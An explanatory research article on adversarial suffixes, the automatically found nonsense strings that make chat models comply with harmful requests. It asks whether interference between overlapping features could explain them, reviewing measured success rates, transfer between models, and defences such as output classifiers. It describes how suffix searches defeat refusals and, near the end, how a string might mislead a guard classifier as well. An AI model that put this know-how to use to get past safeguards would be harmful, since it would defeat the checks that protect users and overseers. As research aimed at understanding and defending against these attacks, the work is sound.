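# Adversarial suffixes and feature overlap: can interference between features explain why nonsense strings switch off a language model's refusals?

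## What an adversarial suffix is, and how a model represents a request

An adversarial suffix is a string of text that makes a chat model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse. The user appends the string, S, to a harmful request, R, without changing the wording of R. An automated search finds S, which often looks to a human reader like a jumble of word fragments and punctuation. Jailbreaks that people write by hand usually mislead the model with a scenario, and a reader can see the trick, whereas S contains no scenario and, as far as a reader can tell, no argument.

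The finding dates from July 2023. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran such a search on open models, then tried the resulting strings on commercial chatbots whose inner workings they could not access. Some of the strings were universal suffixes, meaning that one string worked on many different requests. Some also transferred, meaning that they worked on models that had not been used in the search. Any explanation of the strings has to account for both properties.

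Researchers had steered text models with short nonsense strings before. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for token sequences that force a chosen output regardless of the rest of the input. Putting three unrelated words in front of positive film reviews cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. Other triggers made question-answering models return an answer the researchers had chosen, or made GPT-2, an early language model, produce racist text after innocuous input. None of these models had learned to refuse requests.

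Refusal is a cleaner test than classification. Adding junk words to a review may change its meaning, so a classifier's new verdict is not clearly an error. Zou and colleagues point out that no added text should make a chat model produce harmful content, so the model has failed whenever a string does this.

The search looks for a string that makes the model more likely to begin its response by affirming and repeating the request, on the expectation that it will then give the harmful answer. The search objective measures only the probability of this opening, not refusal or anything else inside the model. A string can therefore work through any internal mechanism that raises this probability, so the existence of such strings does not show which mechanism is responsible.

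"Nonsense" is also only roughly accurate. Zou and colleagues noticed that parts of some strings read like a garbled instruction to begin the answer agreeably, while other strings had much less visible structure. They report anecdotally that searches over several requests and models seemed to produce more readable strings. When a string contains a readable instruction, ordinary instruction-following may explain part of its effect.

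### From text to activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has a vocabulary of more than 128,000 tokens (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*). Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software picks one token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, building the answer one token at a time.

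A chat template adds fixed text around the user's text before the model processes it. The template often starts with a system prompt that gives general instructions. One marker then opens the user's turn, another closes it after the user's text, and a third opens the assistant's turn. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, call everything in the template after the user's text the post-instruction tokens. They concentrate their measurements on these tokens because the model computes the first token of its answer at the last of them. An adversarial suffix goes at the end of the user's text, between the request and the post-instruction tokens.

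At every token position the model holds an activation, which is a vector, or list, of numbers. In Llama 3 8B it has 4,096 entries. The vector starts out as a fixed code for the token at that position, and then passes through a stack of layers, each of which adds to it twice. With x(i) for the activation at position i, one layer does the following:

y(i) = x(i) + Attention(x(1), …, x(i))

new x(i) = y(i) + MLP(y(i))

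The MLP is a small feed-forward network that works on one position at a time. After the last layer, the model turns the final activation into a score for each token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

Attention is the only term in these two lines that involves other positions, so information can pass between tokens only through attention. For each position i, it assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, and adds up information from them in proportion to the weights. Later tokens therefore can't affect earlier ones. Because the suffix S comes after the request, it leaves the activations at the request's tokens unchanged. If those activations mark the request as harmful, they still do so with S in place. S can affect only the activations at its own positions and later ones, most importantly at the post-instruction tokens. There it can add information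 of its own and also reduce the attention available for the request, since the weights sum to one.

Chat models learn to refuse during fine-tuning. Developers first pretrain a model on internet text, much of it objectionable, so it can continue text of every kind. They then fine-tune it, usually with a method in which annotators give their preferences between answers, a second model learns to predict those preferences, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chat model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The chat model then answers harmless requests and refuses harmful ones, but fine-tuning does not necessarily remove what it could do before. Zou and colleagues cite a conjecture that any training which weakens a behaviour without removing it leaves the model open to adversarial prompts, and they consider their own results consistent with it. Arditi and colleagues identified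 a refusal direction in each of 13 open chat models, which is a single direction in activation space whose removal suppresses refusal.

### Features as directions

The idea of a refusal direction rests on an assumption about how activations carry meaning. A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as that the text is in French or that it mentions a dog, but the word has no settled definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which seems wrong because it includes arbitrary mixtures of "cat" and "car". The second counts only concepts that humans understand, which excludes anything a model has discovered and people have not. Elhage and colleagues tentatively chose the third, which defines features as properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably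 devote a neuron of their own, and they acknowledged that this is slightly circular.

Under the linear representation hypothesis, each feature also corresponds to a direction in activation space. An activation is then approximately the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength on the present input. The strengths may depend on the text in complicated ways, and only the step from strengths to activation has to be linear. Early support came from word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". Stevinson and colleagues point to further evidence from interventions, in which researchers shift an activation along a feature's direction and the model's output changes accordingly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes representations of days and months that fit this picture less easily because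 they lie on circles, and a circle needs a plane, not a single line. The hypothesis about adversarial suffixes assumes the simpler picture, in which every feature is one direction.

Projecting an activation onto a feature's direction gives a reading of that feature's strength. For a direction of length one, this means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the products. Suppose activations have only two entries, feature A has the direction (1, 0), and feature B has the direction (0, 1). If A has strength 3 and B has strength 2, the activation is (3, 2), and projection gives 3 for A and 2 for B. Both readings are correct because the directions are perpendicular.

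If B is tilted to (0.6, 0.8), which still has length one, the same two strengths give the activation (4.2, 1.6). Projection then returns 4.2 for A and 3.8 for B, and both readings are too high. If A is switched off and B stays at 2, the activation is (1.2, 1.6), and projection still returns 1.2 for A. This false reading is called interference, and it appears whenever an active feature's direction overlaps with the one being read.

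### Superposition

A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, so a network that avoids interference this way can store only n features. Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, which makes some of them overlap. Shi and colleagues work through the smallest symmetrical example, three arrows of length 1 in a plane, 120 degrees apart. Projecting any arrow onto another gives −1/2, so when one feature is active at strength 1, its reading is 1 and the other two readings are −1/2. If the network then sets negative readings to zero, as a common component called a ReLU does, all three readings are correct, and two dimensions have held three features without error. When all three features are active at equal strength, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, the same as if none were active, so no method of reading can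 tell the two cases apart.

Superposition therefore benefits a network when features are sparse, meaning that few of them are active on any one input. The number of directions that fit into a space at nearly right angles grows exponentially with its dimension, so a space with thousands of dimensions could in principle hold far more features than dimensions, with each pair overlapping only slightly. Elhage and colleagues saw superposition emerge during training in small networks that had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network kept two of them at right angles and dropped the rest, but when they were rarely active, it arranged all five as a pentagon.

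It is less certain how far this carries over to large language models, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". One argument that it does carry over is that Llama 3 8B computes scores for more than 128,000 tokens from activations with 4,096 entries, so the directions for those tokens cannot all be at right angles. People also often cite the fact that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. Shi and colleagues note that it also happens when feature directions are perpendicular but do not line up with the neurons. For example, if two features each start aligned with one neuron and both are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but the features still do not interfere. Testing for superposition requires measuring the angles between feature directions, which is only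 possible if the directions are known.

### Sparse autoencoders

The features of a real model are not known in advance, so researchers usually estimate them with a sparse autoencoder, a second, much simpler network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activations. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of strengths, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder holds a dictionary with one direction for each entry in the list. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds the results, which should give back the original activation. Training lowers the reconstruction error, while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps down the number of nonzero strengths (the active-feature count, or L0). Keeping this number small is supposed to make each entry stand for one thing.

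In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 entries for Google's Gemma-2-2B, 32 times the number of values in an activation, with 80 to 320 entries active at a time. Researchers choose a dictionary's size before training, so it is not a count of the model's features.

A faithful reconstruction also doesn't show that the dictionary's entries are the right ones. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial data whose true features they knew: 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, some often and most rarely. Three of four leading types of sparse autoencoder found only 7–9% of the true directions, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of entries active on every input, found 43%. The autoencoders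 recovered almost only the most frequent features. An adversarial suffix looks unlike ordinary text and may well depend on rare features, for which a dictionary is least reliable.

The true features behind a real language model's activations are unknown, so the same researchers compared trained autoencoders with versions in which they had held some components at or near random values. On a standard measure of interpretability, the partly random versions scored 0.87 and the trained ones 0.90. On a test of targeted edits to the model's behaviour, the partly random versions scored 0.73 and the trained ones 0.72. A plausible label on a dictionary entry is therefore weak evidence that the model uses anything corresponding to that entry.

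Another check is whether repeating the training produces the same entries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. With about 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the entries in one had a close counterpart in the other. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of the features the model actually uses. Agreement improves slowly with more training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared small training runs on Gemma-2-2B with a reference run on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, the reconstruction was close to the reference, but only 2% of entries matched strictly. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

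Ghosh and colleagues also cite work in which the individual entries change from one run to the next but the spaces they span stay similar, and in which the unstable entries carry little of the signal. On that reading, different runs describe much the same region of activation space with different sets of axes. It would then be safer to claim that a suffix moves the activation within some region than that it switches on a particular entry.

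Two further faults bear on refusal in particular. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only tries to reconstruct activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions. In ordinary use of a chat model, harmful requests and refusals occur together most of the time, so a single entry might represent both harmfulness and refusal. Shi and colleagues describe the second fault, absorption, in which the entry for a general concept is inactive on some inputs that contain the concept because a more specific entry represents it instead. If a refusal entry becomes inactive when a suffix is present, the model may have stopped representing refusal, or other entries in the dictionary may represent it.

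### The question

The idea that adversarial inputs exploit superposition comes from work on smaller systems. Stevinson and colleagues argue that interference stays manageable on natural inputs because most features are inactive, but that an attacker can construct inputs that activate features in combinations never found in natural data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports this pattern in toy models without special training against attacks. Clean inputs activated relatively few features, with little interference among them, while adversarial inputs activated many interfering features at once.

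In a chat model, one of the three arrows could represent refusal, active at strength 1 because the request is harmful. If the other two were also active at strength 1, the reading for refusal would fall to zero, whatever they represented, even though the refusal feature itself was as active as before. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the overlaps would be much closer to zero than −1/2, so a string would have to combine a great many of them to have the same effect.

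An adversarial suffix may work by activating features that are unrelated to refusal but whose directions overlap with the directions that govern it. Or it may work for another reason, such as activating features that do affect whether the model complies, or drawing attention away from the request before the model begins its answer.

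## How the strings behave across requests and models

Researchers can compare inputs with outputs to measure how often adversarial suffixes work, which requests and models they work on, and how much they can be edited and still work. These measurements don't require examining a model's activations.

### Success on the model used in the search

Zou and colleagues first tested their suffix search on two open chat models of the same size, using AdvBench, a benchmark they wrote that includes 500 harmful requests. Vicuna-7B had been fine-tuned on ChatGPT's replies, while Meta had given Llama-2-7B-Chat more thorough safety training. In one experiment, the researchers searched for a separate suffix for each of 100 requests, and the attack succeeded on 99% of them with Vicuna and 56% with Llama 2. In another, they searched for a single suffix that would work on 25 requests at once. It succeeded on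 100% of those requests with Vicuna and 88% with Llama 2, and almost as often on 100 new requests (98% and 84%).

A suffix that works nearly as well on new requests as on those used to find it cannot depend much on the wording of any one request. It probably acts on something that many harmful requests have in common. On Llama 2, the universal suffix outperformed suffixes tailored to single requests, but the two figures come from different sets of requests, and the universal figure comes from a single search.

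Meade, Patel and Reddy (2025), in *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, saw similar generalisation on four open models that had learned to refuse by imitating example answers. Suffixes from a search over 25 requests raised the rate of harmful answers more on 25 unseen requests from the same benchmark than on the requests used in the search. The suffixes also worked on requests for hate speech and on controversial topics, which the search had not included. Meade and colleagues caution that all these requests were of similar length and many were similar in style. In the title of an earlier version, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024), "universal" referred to models, not requests. The published version describes transfer as inconsistent instead.

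The 2023 success rates are probably too high. Zou and colleagues counted any reasonable attempt to carry out the request as a success, using human judgement where necessary. Meade and colleagues describe the test as string-based, meaning that it checks answers for set phrases. A useless answer can pass such a test. In *Unleashing the Unseen*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge whether an attack succeeded and rate the answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. They made 1,000 suffixes with the 2023 method and kept the best. It succeeded on 76.7% of AdvBench requests with Llama-2-7B-Chat, but the average harmfulness was only 2.94. With Vicuna, the method had a success rate of 94.6% and an average harmfulness of 4.71.

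Keeping the best of 1,000 also hides how often the search fails. Meade and colleagues ran three searches directly on Llama-2-13B-Chat, and the suffixes raised the rate of harmful answers by an average of four percentage points. They then made three suffixes by searching on the 7B and 13B versions together, and two of these produced no harmful answers on either model. Strings that switch off Llama 2's refusals exist, but a given search often fails to find one.

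### Transfer to other models

Zou and colleagues tested transfer by searching for suffixes on Vicuna and on Guanaco, another family of open models, and then trying them on commercial models with 388 new requests. The table gives the 2023 attack success rates in per cent.

| Target model | Request alone | With a plain instruction to open agreeably | Best single suffix | Any of four strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
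| GPT-3.5 | 1.8 | 5.7 | 47.4 | 86.6 |
| GPT-4 | 8.0 | 13.1 | 34.5 | 46.9 |
| Claude 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 37.6 | 47.9 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 36.1 | 66.0 |
| Claude 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.8 | 2.1 |

The last column is the highest because it counts a request as a success if any of four strings worked. PaLM 2 also got eight attempts at each request. The plain instruction, which asks in English for an agreeable opening, worked at most 13% of the time on these models. So even where a suffix contains fragments of such an instruction, the instruction is unlikely to account for the whole effect.

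Transfer was strongest to GPT-3.5, and Zou and colleagues suspect this is because Vicuna was trained on GPT-3.5's answers. Adding Guanaco to the search raised the attack's success rate on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but lowered it on GPT-4 from 34.5% to 29.1%. In one search, transfer to commercial models rose and then declined, even though the string did not get worse on the open models. Part of a suffix's effect therefore seems to depend on peculiarities of the models used in the search.

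Meade and colleagues tested transfer on 13 open models with 25 requests, using the classifier Llama-Guard to grade the answers. They measured how much a suffix raised the attack success rate compared with the same requests without it. Six of the models, from the Llama 2, Gemma and Starling families, had received safety training based on preferences between answers. On all six, suffixes from Vicuna and Guanaco produced a mean rise close to zero. Some suffixes transferred to Koala-7B, Guanaco-7B and MPT-7B-Chat, which had no such training, but OpenChat-3.5-7B resisted them despite also lacking it. Suffixes did not transfer reliably even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2, and two other search methods gave similarly uneven results.

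These findings are consistent with the 2023 results. When Meade and colleagues used the original grader and randomly chosen AdvBench requests, they obtained similar rates on the open models both teams had tested. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They attribute the different conclusions to their wider range of models. They claim only that the search does not reliably find a suffix that transfers to the six resistant models, not that no such suffix could exist.

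It is harder to say which property of a model predicts transfer. Meade and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama 2 base model on answers from Llama-2-7B-Chat. The resulting model refused plain harmful requests about as reliably as models with preference training, but a search on it found effective suffixes much sooner, so a model's refusal of plain requests is a poor guide to its resistance to suffixes. The evidence on preference training is mixed. This result seems to favour it as the explanation, but when they trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters twice on the same data, once by imitation and once with a preference method, the two versions were about equally vulnerable. Scale and the amount of data may matter too, and several of the resistant models had also gone through extensive red-teaming, in which people try to break a model so that its developers can fix the faults. Another proposal is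 that models with similar training arrange their features in similar ways, which is easier to test in small networks whose features are known.

### Small edits and unusual text

In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) used the 2023 search to look for nonsense prompts that make a model output a chosen text word for word. (This is James Zou, not Andy Zou of the 2023 paper.) They tested two sizes each of Vicuna and Llama 2 on 800 short target texts from Wikipedia, news headlines, work emails and AdvBench's harmful strings. The prompts were entirely nonsense, with no readable request.

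Removing or replacing a single token made over 70% of the successful prompts fail. Changing two or more tokens made over 90% fail. Moving tokens around also made over 90% fail, rising to more than 95% when at least four were out of place. Many of the prompts for Llama 2 were full of punctuation, and removing it made 97% fail.

Reproducing a text exactly is a stricter test than answering a request, so a suffix that only has to prevent a refusal may tolerate more editing. However, Meade and colleagues cite work by Robey and others, who found that many jailbreak attacks are sensitive to changes in individual characters and built a defence on that sensitivity.

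This fragility fits poorly with the simplest version of the interference hypothesis. If a string worked by adding up many small overlaps, spread evenly over its tokens, losing one token should remove only a small part of the effect. A single edit would make the string fail only if it had barely reached the threshold for success, or if its tokens depended on one another through attention. However, Zou and colleagues found that suffixes can work on models that split the same text into completely different tokens, a far bigger change than swapping one token. The two findings concern different strings and tasks. The strings that transfer between models may also be the ones that better survive edits, but nobody in these studies compared the two properties string by string.

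The same strings are easy to recognise as unusual. Cherepanova and Zou scored prompts by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a given model. For Llama-2-7B, the nonsense prompts averaged 11.7, random tokens 11.6 and natural prompts 4.1. A filter that rejects improbable text would catch nearly all such strings, but it would not distinguish an attack from harmless gibberish, and it would presumably also stop some legitimate input, such as fragments of code. It would not help against fluent attacks either, such as those produced by AutoDAN, one of the other search methods that Meade and colleagues tested, which looks for jailbreaks that read like ordinary prose.

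Cherepanova and Zou found that the nonsense prompts were as improbable as random tokens but more structured. When they measured how uncertain each token is given the one before it, the prompts fell between random strings and natural language.

### Random strings

Any string of 20 strange tokens might disturb a model. Arditi and colleagues controlled for this when they measured how an adversarial suffix affects the refusal direction. They ran each of 128 harmful requests through a small chat model, Qwen 1.8B Chat, on its own, with the adversarial suffix, and with a newly drawn random suffix of the same length.

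The 2023 success rates come with a rougher control. Zou and colleagues compared their search with two weaker ones that produced suffixes of the same length and also aimed to make the model begin its reply agreeably. The weaker methods' suffixes succeeded on 0–1% of requests with Llama 2 and on 3–11% with Vicuna. Because these suffixes were chosen by a search, they should, if anything, have done better than random ones. Appending unusual text is therefore not enough to defeat refusals in these two models, at least at this length.

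Two smaller comparisons are consistent with this. Zhao and colleagues appended 20 exclamation marks to each of 100 harmful requests and found that they barely influenced the model's final activation, while suffixes from the 2023 method influenced it strongly. According to Cherepanova and Zou, a model given only random tokens typically replies that the question makes no sense.

### Whether the strings mean something to a model

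If ordinary nonsense does nothing, a successful suffix may be meaningful to the model. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) proposes that such strings work because the model represents them much as it would represent meaningful text. The evidence came from strings that made a model produce racist text. Their representations were close to those of racist sentences, including sentences not used to find the strings. This closeness is suggestive, but it does not show that the model uses the strings as it would use the sentences.

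In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) tested whether a garbled prompt can produce the same answers as an ordinary one. They took 100 ordinary prompts and had Vicuna generate 100 answers to each. For each prompt, they then searched for a garbled one that made those answers as probable as possible. They compared the two using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if both prompts give every possible output the same probability and grows as the probabilities differ. As a benchmark, they gave GPT-4 the same 100 answers and had it suggest a readable prompt that might have produced them. When the search started from GPT-4's suggestion, the resulting garbled prompt was, in 92% of cases, closer to the original by this measure than the suggestion was.

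The garbled prompts also worked on other models. Melamed and colleagues gave them to 14 models, and GPT-4 graded from 1 to 3 how well the responses answered the original prompts. On Vicuna-7B itself, responses to 71 of the 100 garbled prompts got the top grade. The figure was 64 on Llama-2-7B-Chat, 62 on GPT-4, 75 on Gemini Pro and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku, the lowest of all. In a separate test on Pythia, a family of models of different sizes trained on the same data, garbled prompts from large models carried over well to small ones, but less well in the other direction.

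Llama-2-7B-Chat responds to garbled prompts from Vicuna almost as well as Vicuna does, yet suffixes from Vicuna hardly ever defeat its refusals. Its resistance is therefore unlikely to come from a general inability to process garbled text.

Many of these prompts keep words from the original. The garbled version of a question about how to aerate soil, for example, still contains "aerate soil". Melamed and colleagues replaced tokens one at a time with a marker for unknown text. This generally changed the output more for garbled prompts than for natural ones, so the meaningless-looking tokens mattered too. The effect of shuffling tokens varied by model. For Pythia and Phi-2, nearly every natural prompt was more sensitive to token order than its garbled counterpart. There was no clear difference for Vicuna, and for Mistral the garbled prompts were more sensitive. *Evil twins are not that evil*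 (2024) notes earlier work in which machine-made prompts were less robust to reordering, so the effect of order seems to depend on the model and probably on the search used to find the prompts.

A more demanding test is whether garbled text can convey facts. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) searched for garbled versions of short passages from which two models, Vicuna and Mistral, could reconstruct the originals. They then asked plain-English questions about the passages. One set of passages described invented entities, so that a model could not answer from memory, and another consisted of 100 easy arithmetic problems. The search started from a version of each passage with its words shuffled and special characters inserted, and this version also served as the control.

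On five models not used in the search, accuracy on questions about invented entities averaged 98% with the original passages, 80% with the garbled ones and 54% with the shuffled ones. For arithmetic, the averages were 88%, 54% and 27%. Shuffled keywords are thus enough to answer about half of the factual questions, and the garbled passages found by the search raise accuracy further. Pretrained models without chat training could also solve the garbled arithmetic problems, at about half their normal accuracy, so the ability does not come from learning to follow instructions.

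Duan and colleagues also fine-tuned models on garbled versions of 1,000 instructions, with the answers left in plain English. These models did about as well as models trained on the readable instructions, but the result is weaker than it looks. On a test of common sense, Llama-3-8B scored 0.579 after training on garbled instructions, 0.569 with random tokens in their place and 0.604 with no instructions at all, so the answers alone may have taught the model what it needed. The larger Llama-3-70B scored higher with garbled instructions (0.693) than with random tokens (0.668), but lower than with readable instructions (0.748).

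Duan and colleagues conclude that models filter out the noise and infer the meaning from the relevant words. This is hard to reconcile with Melamed and colleagues' finding that most tokens in a garbled prompt matter. The findings may differ because Duan's team searched for a text that a model can translate back, while Melamed's team searched for a prompt with the same effect on the output.

All these strings replaced a harmless text, whereas an adversarial suffix has to overcome a refusal. Cherepanova and Zou studied a more similar case, since a quarter of their target texts were harmful. With Llama-2-7B they found a working prompt for 55% of the harmful texts, 40% of the Wikipedia sentences, 29% of the headlines and 20% of the email sentences. They read this as a sign that safety training does not extend to such unusual inputs. But the harmful texts were also among the most predictable,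 and predictable texts were generally easier to elicit, so predictability may explain part of the difference. The prompts shared only about two of their 20 tokens with the target, and prompts that shared more did not succeed more often. However, prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki", a word that never occurred in the sentences themselves, so the search seems to have found an association that the model learned in training.

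Zhao and colleagues tested actual suffixes on refused requests. They began with 1,000 harmless prompts and had a model rewrite the answers either as poems or as point-by-point lists. Using only this harmless data, they then searched for a suffix that would produce each style on any prompt. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, each suffix produced its style on about 87–88% of new harmless prompts. When they added the suffixes to 520 harmful requests, the list suffix had an attack success rate of 67.8% and the poem suffix 0.0%, as graded by GPT-4.

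The list suffix shows that a string can defeat refusals as a side effect of an ordinary request about style. A plausible reason is that helpful answers are often numbered lists and refusals rarely are. If so, the suffix works by activating something relevant to compliance, and interference is not needed to explain the effect. But behaviour alone cannot distinguish this explanation from interference, because the direction for list-like answers might happen to overlap with the refusal direction while the direction for poems does not.

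Zhao and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, searching for suffixes on harmful requests and answers and then appending them to harmless prompts. Some suffixes imposed a recognisable style, such as answers that resembled basic programming or repeated themselves endlessly. Others had no effect that the researchers could identify, though they acknowledge they may have missed one. The clearest examples they describe used input vectors that correspond to no real tokens, which gives a search far more freedom than text does.

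Glitch tokens, a different cause of odd behaviour, are vocabulary entries that almost never appeared in a model's training text, so training barely adjusted their vectors. A single glitch token can make a model reply erratically, whereas adversarial suffixes consist largely of familiar word fragments and punctuation and depend on how these are combined. Suffixes can also transfer to models with other vocabularies, which would usually have no counterpart to a poorly trained entry in the first model. Glitch tokens are therefore a poor explanation for suffixes in general, though a particular suffix could contain one.

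### Deployed systems in 2026

In a commercial chatbot, separate classifiers may check the user's text before the model answers and the answer before the user sees it, so a suffix that would defeat the model's own refusal can still fail. This problem affects even the earliest reported success rates. Zou and colleagues noticed what seemed to be a content filter in Claude's chat interface and thought it might have lowered their success rate. Meade and colleagues left commercial models out of their main analysis because outsiders cannot know which filters, system prompts or specific fixes are in place.

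Anthropic has published the most detail about such protection. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier for inputs and another for outputs, and lists the 2023 suffix attack among the methods that the output classifier mitigates. The output classifier can help because it can detect a harmful answer written in plain language, even if a suffix led the model to write it.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that people could get past this first design, for instance by having the model disguise its answer. They replaced the input classifier with one that evaluates each answer together with the preceding conversation. The final version adds simple classifiers that detect harmful content from the guarded model's activations. It flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the first design. In more than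 1,700 hours of attempts, no participant found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would.

These results cover jailbreaks of every kind, so they do not give a success rate for nonsense suffixes. The tests were also limited to questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Experts outside the main programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though this took considerable effort and automated tools. The classifier that sees the whole conversation is itself a fine-tuned language model, and any suffix in the user's text reaches it too. In principle, an attacker could search for a string that misleads both the classifier and the model it protects. Zou and colleagues expected this in 2023, noting that attackers had beaten every such detector for images.

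A nonsense suffix may fail on a deployed chatbot because the model still refuses, or because a classifier blocks an answer the model would have given. Only the first case bears on superposition, and telling the two apart requires testing the model without the classifier.

### The facts to be explained

- One suffix can work on many different harmful requests, including requests that were not part of the search.
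- Transfer is real but uneven. It is common among some models with related training and close to zero on several with thorough safety training, even from a smaller or larger version of the same model.
- Models that refuse plain requests equally well can differ greatly in their resistance to suffixes.
- Repeated searches on one model yield strings of very different strength, and unusual text of the same length rarely defeats refusals.
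- Small edits disable most nonsense prompts that produce an exact text, yet some suffixes work on models that split them into different tokens.
- Some strings convey recoverable meaning or impose a style of answer, while others have no effect that researchers can name apart from the jailbreak itself.

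## The theory: how overlapping features could flip a refusal, and what else could

### Interference as a sum

Suppose a layer represents M features, and feature i has a direction v(i) of length one and a strength a(i) on the present input. Under the linear representation hypothesis, the activation is

h = a(1) v(1) + a(2) v(2) + … + a(M) v(M)

Projecting h onto v(j) gives the reading of feature j. Every feature in the sum contributes its strength multiplied by the overlap between its direction and v(j). Since v(j) overlaps with itself by exactly 1, the strength of j comes through unchanged, and the other features add to it or subtract from it:

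reading of j = a(j) + the sum, over every other feature i, of a(i) × overlap(i, j)

In the account by Stevinson and colleagues, the second term is the interference. On natural inputs most feature strengths are zero, so most parts of this term are zero too. Shi and colleagues give an upper bound of k × μ on the interference when k other features are active, none of them stronger than 1, and no overlap is larger than μ. The interference reaches this bound only if all the contributions have the same sign. If the signs are random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical total grows with the square root of k.

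A network can also discard small false readings by adding a negative number, called a bias, to each reading before a ReLU sets negative values to zero. A bias of −0.25 turns a false reading of 0.2 into zero, but it also lowers a true reading of 2 to 1.75. The small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained learned such biases when their features were very sparse.

A negative bias does little to protect refusals, because it works by stopping interference from switching on features that should be off. A harmful request turns the refusal feature on, and an attacker wants to lower that feature's reading, which the bias also lowers. Interference could also defeat a refusal by raising the reading of a feature that favours compliance, but then it has to overcome the bias. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* describes this second route, in which an attacker coordinates many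 small activations until their sum exceeds the bias.

The formula assumes that later layers read a feature along the feature's own direction, which they need not do. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes the direction that represents a feature from the direction along which a later layer reads it. Suppose feature A has direction (1, 0) and feature B has direction (0.6, 0.8). A layer that reads A along (1, −0.75) measures A exactly, whatever the value of B, because (1, −0.75) is at right angles to B. With more features than dimensions, no choice of reading directions removes all the interference, but a good choice can reduce it. The overlap that matters for refusal is therefore between the features a suffix switches on and the direction along which later layers read refusal, and the angles between feature directions are only a proxy for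 it.

### An illustration with numbers

This example uses invented numbers to show the scale of the effect. Suppose activations have 4,096 entries, as in Llama 3 8B. Two random directions then typically overlap by about 1/√4,096, or 1/64. Suppose also that a harmful request produces a refusal reading of 2, and the model refuses whenever the reading is above 1. A suffix then switches on 100 unrelated features at strength 1, each overlapping with the refusal direction by 1/64, either positively or negatively.

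If the signs are random, the features typically shift the reading by √100 × 1/64, or about 0.16, and the model still refuses. The reading would reach the threshold by chance only if at least 82 of the 100 features opposed refusal, which would happen less than once in ten billion draws. If all 100 oppose refusal, they lower the reading by 100/64, or about 1.56, to 0.44. The model then complies, although the refusal feature is still active at strength 2 and no other feature has shifted the reading by more than 0.016.

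An attacker who could choose features freely would need far fewer of them. Overlaps between random directions vary in size, and among 100,000 features some would oppose refusal three or four times as strongly as the typical 1/64. Activating fewer than 20 of the most opposed features at strength 1 would bring the reading below the threshold.

Many barely active features can also produce the same shift. At the typical overlap, 640 opposed features at strength 0.1 lower the reading by 1. Stevinson and colleagues show that in a linear network, the most effective input change of a given overall size moves each input in proportion to its overlap with the difference between the two competing outputs. The best attack of this kind therefore makes small changes to all the inputs that overlap, and deleting all weak activations should undo much of it.

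### Random inputs and chosen ones

Compressed sensing is the mathematics of recovering a sparse list of numbers from fewer measurements than the list has entries. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* uses it to explain why interference is harmless on ordinary inputs and dangerous under attack, arguing that the theory guarantees recovery only under random conditions. That is true for simple readouts, but the classical theorem's guarantee is not limited to random conditions.

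Garg and colleagues explain that the classical theorem covers every sparse list, including one that an attacker has picked. With m possible features and at most k active, a width proportional to k × log(m/k) is enough to recover all the strengths exactly. However, the decoder has to solve an optimisation problem for each activation to find the list with the smallest total strength that would have produced it. Garg and colleagues prove that if the decoder only projects onto fixed directions, the width must grow much faster, almost with the square of k, to stay within a fixed error on every sparse input. They also prove that adding a bias and an activation function such as a ReLU does not help much.

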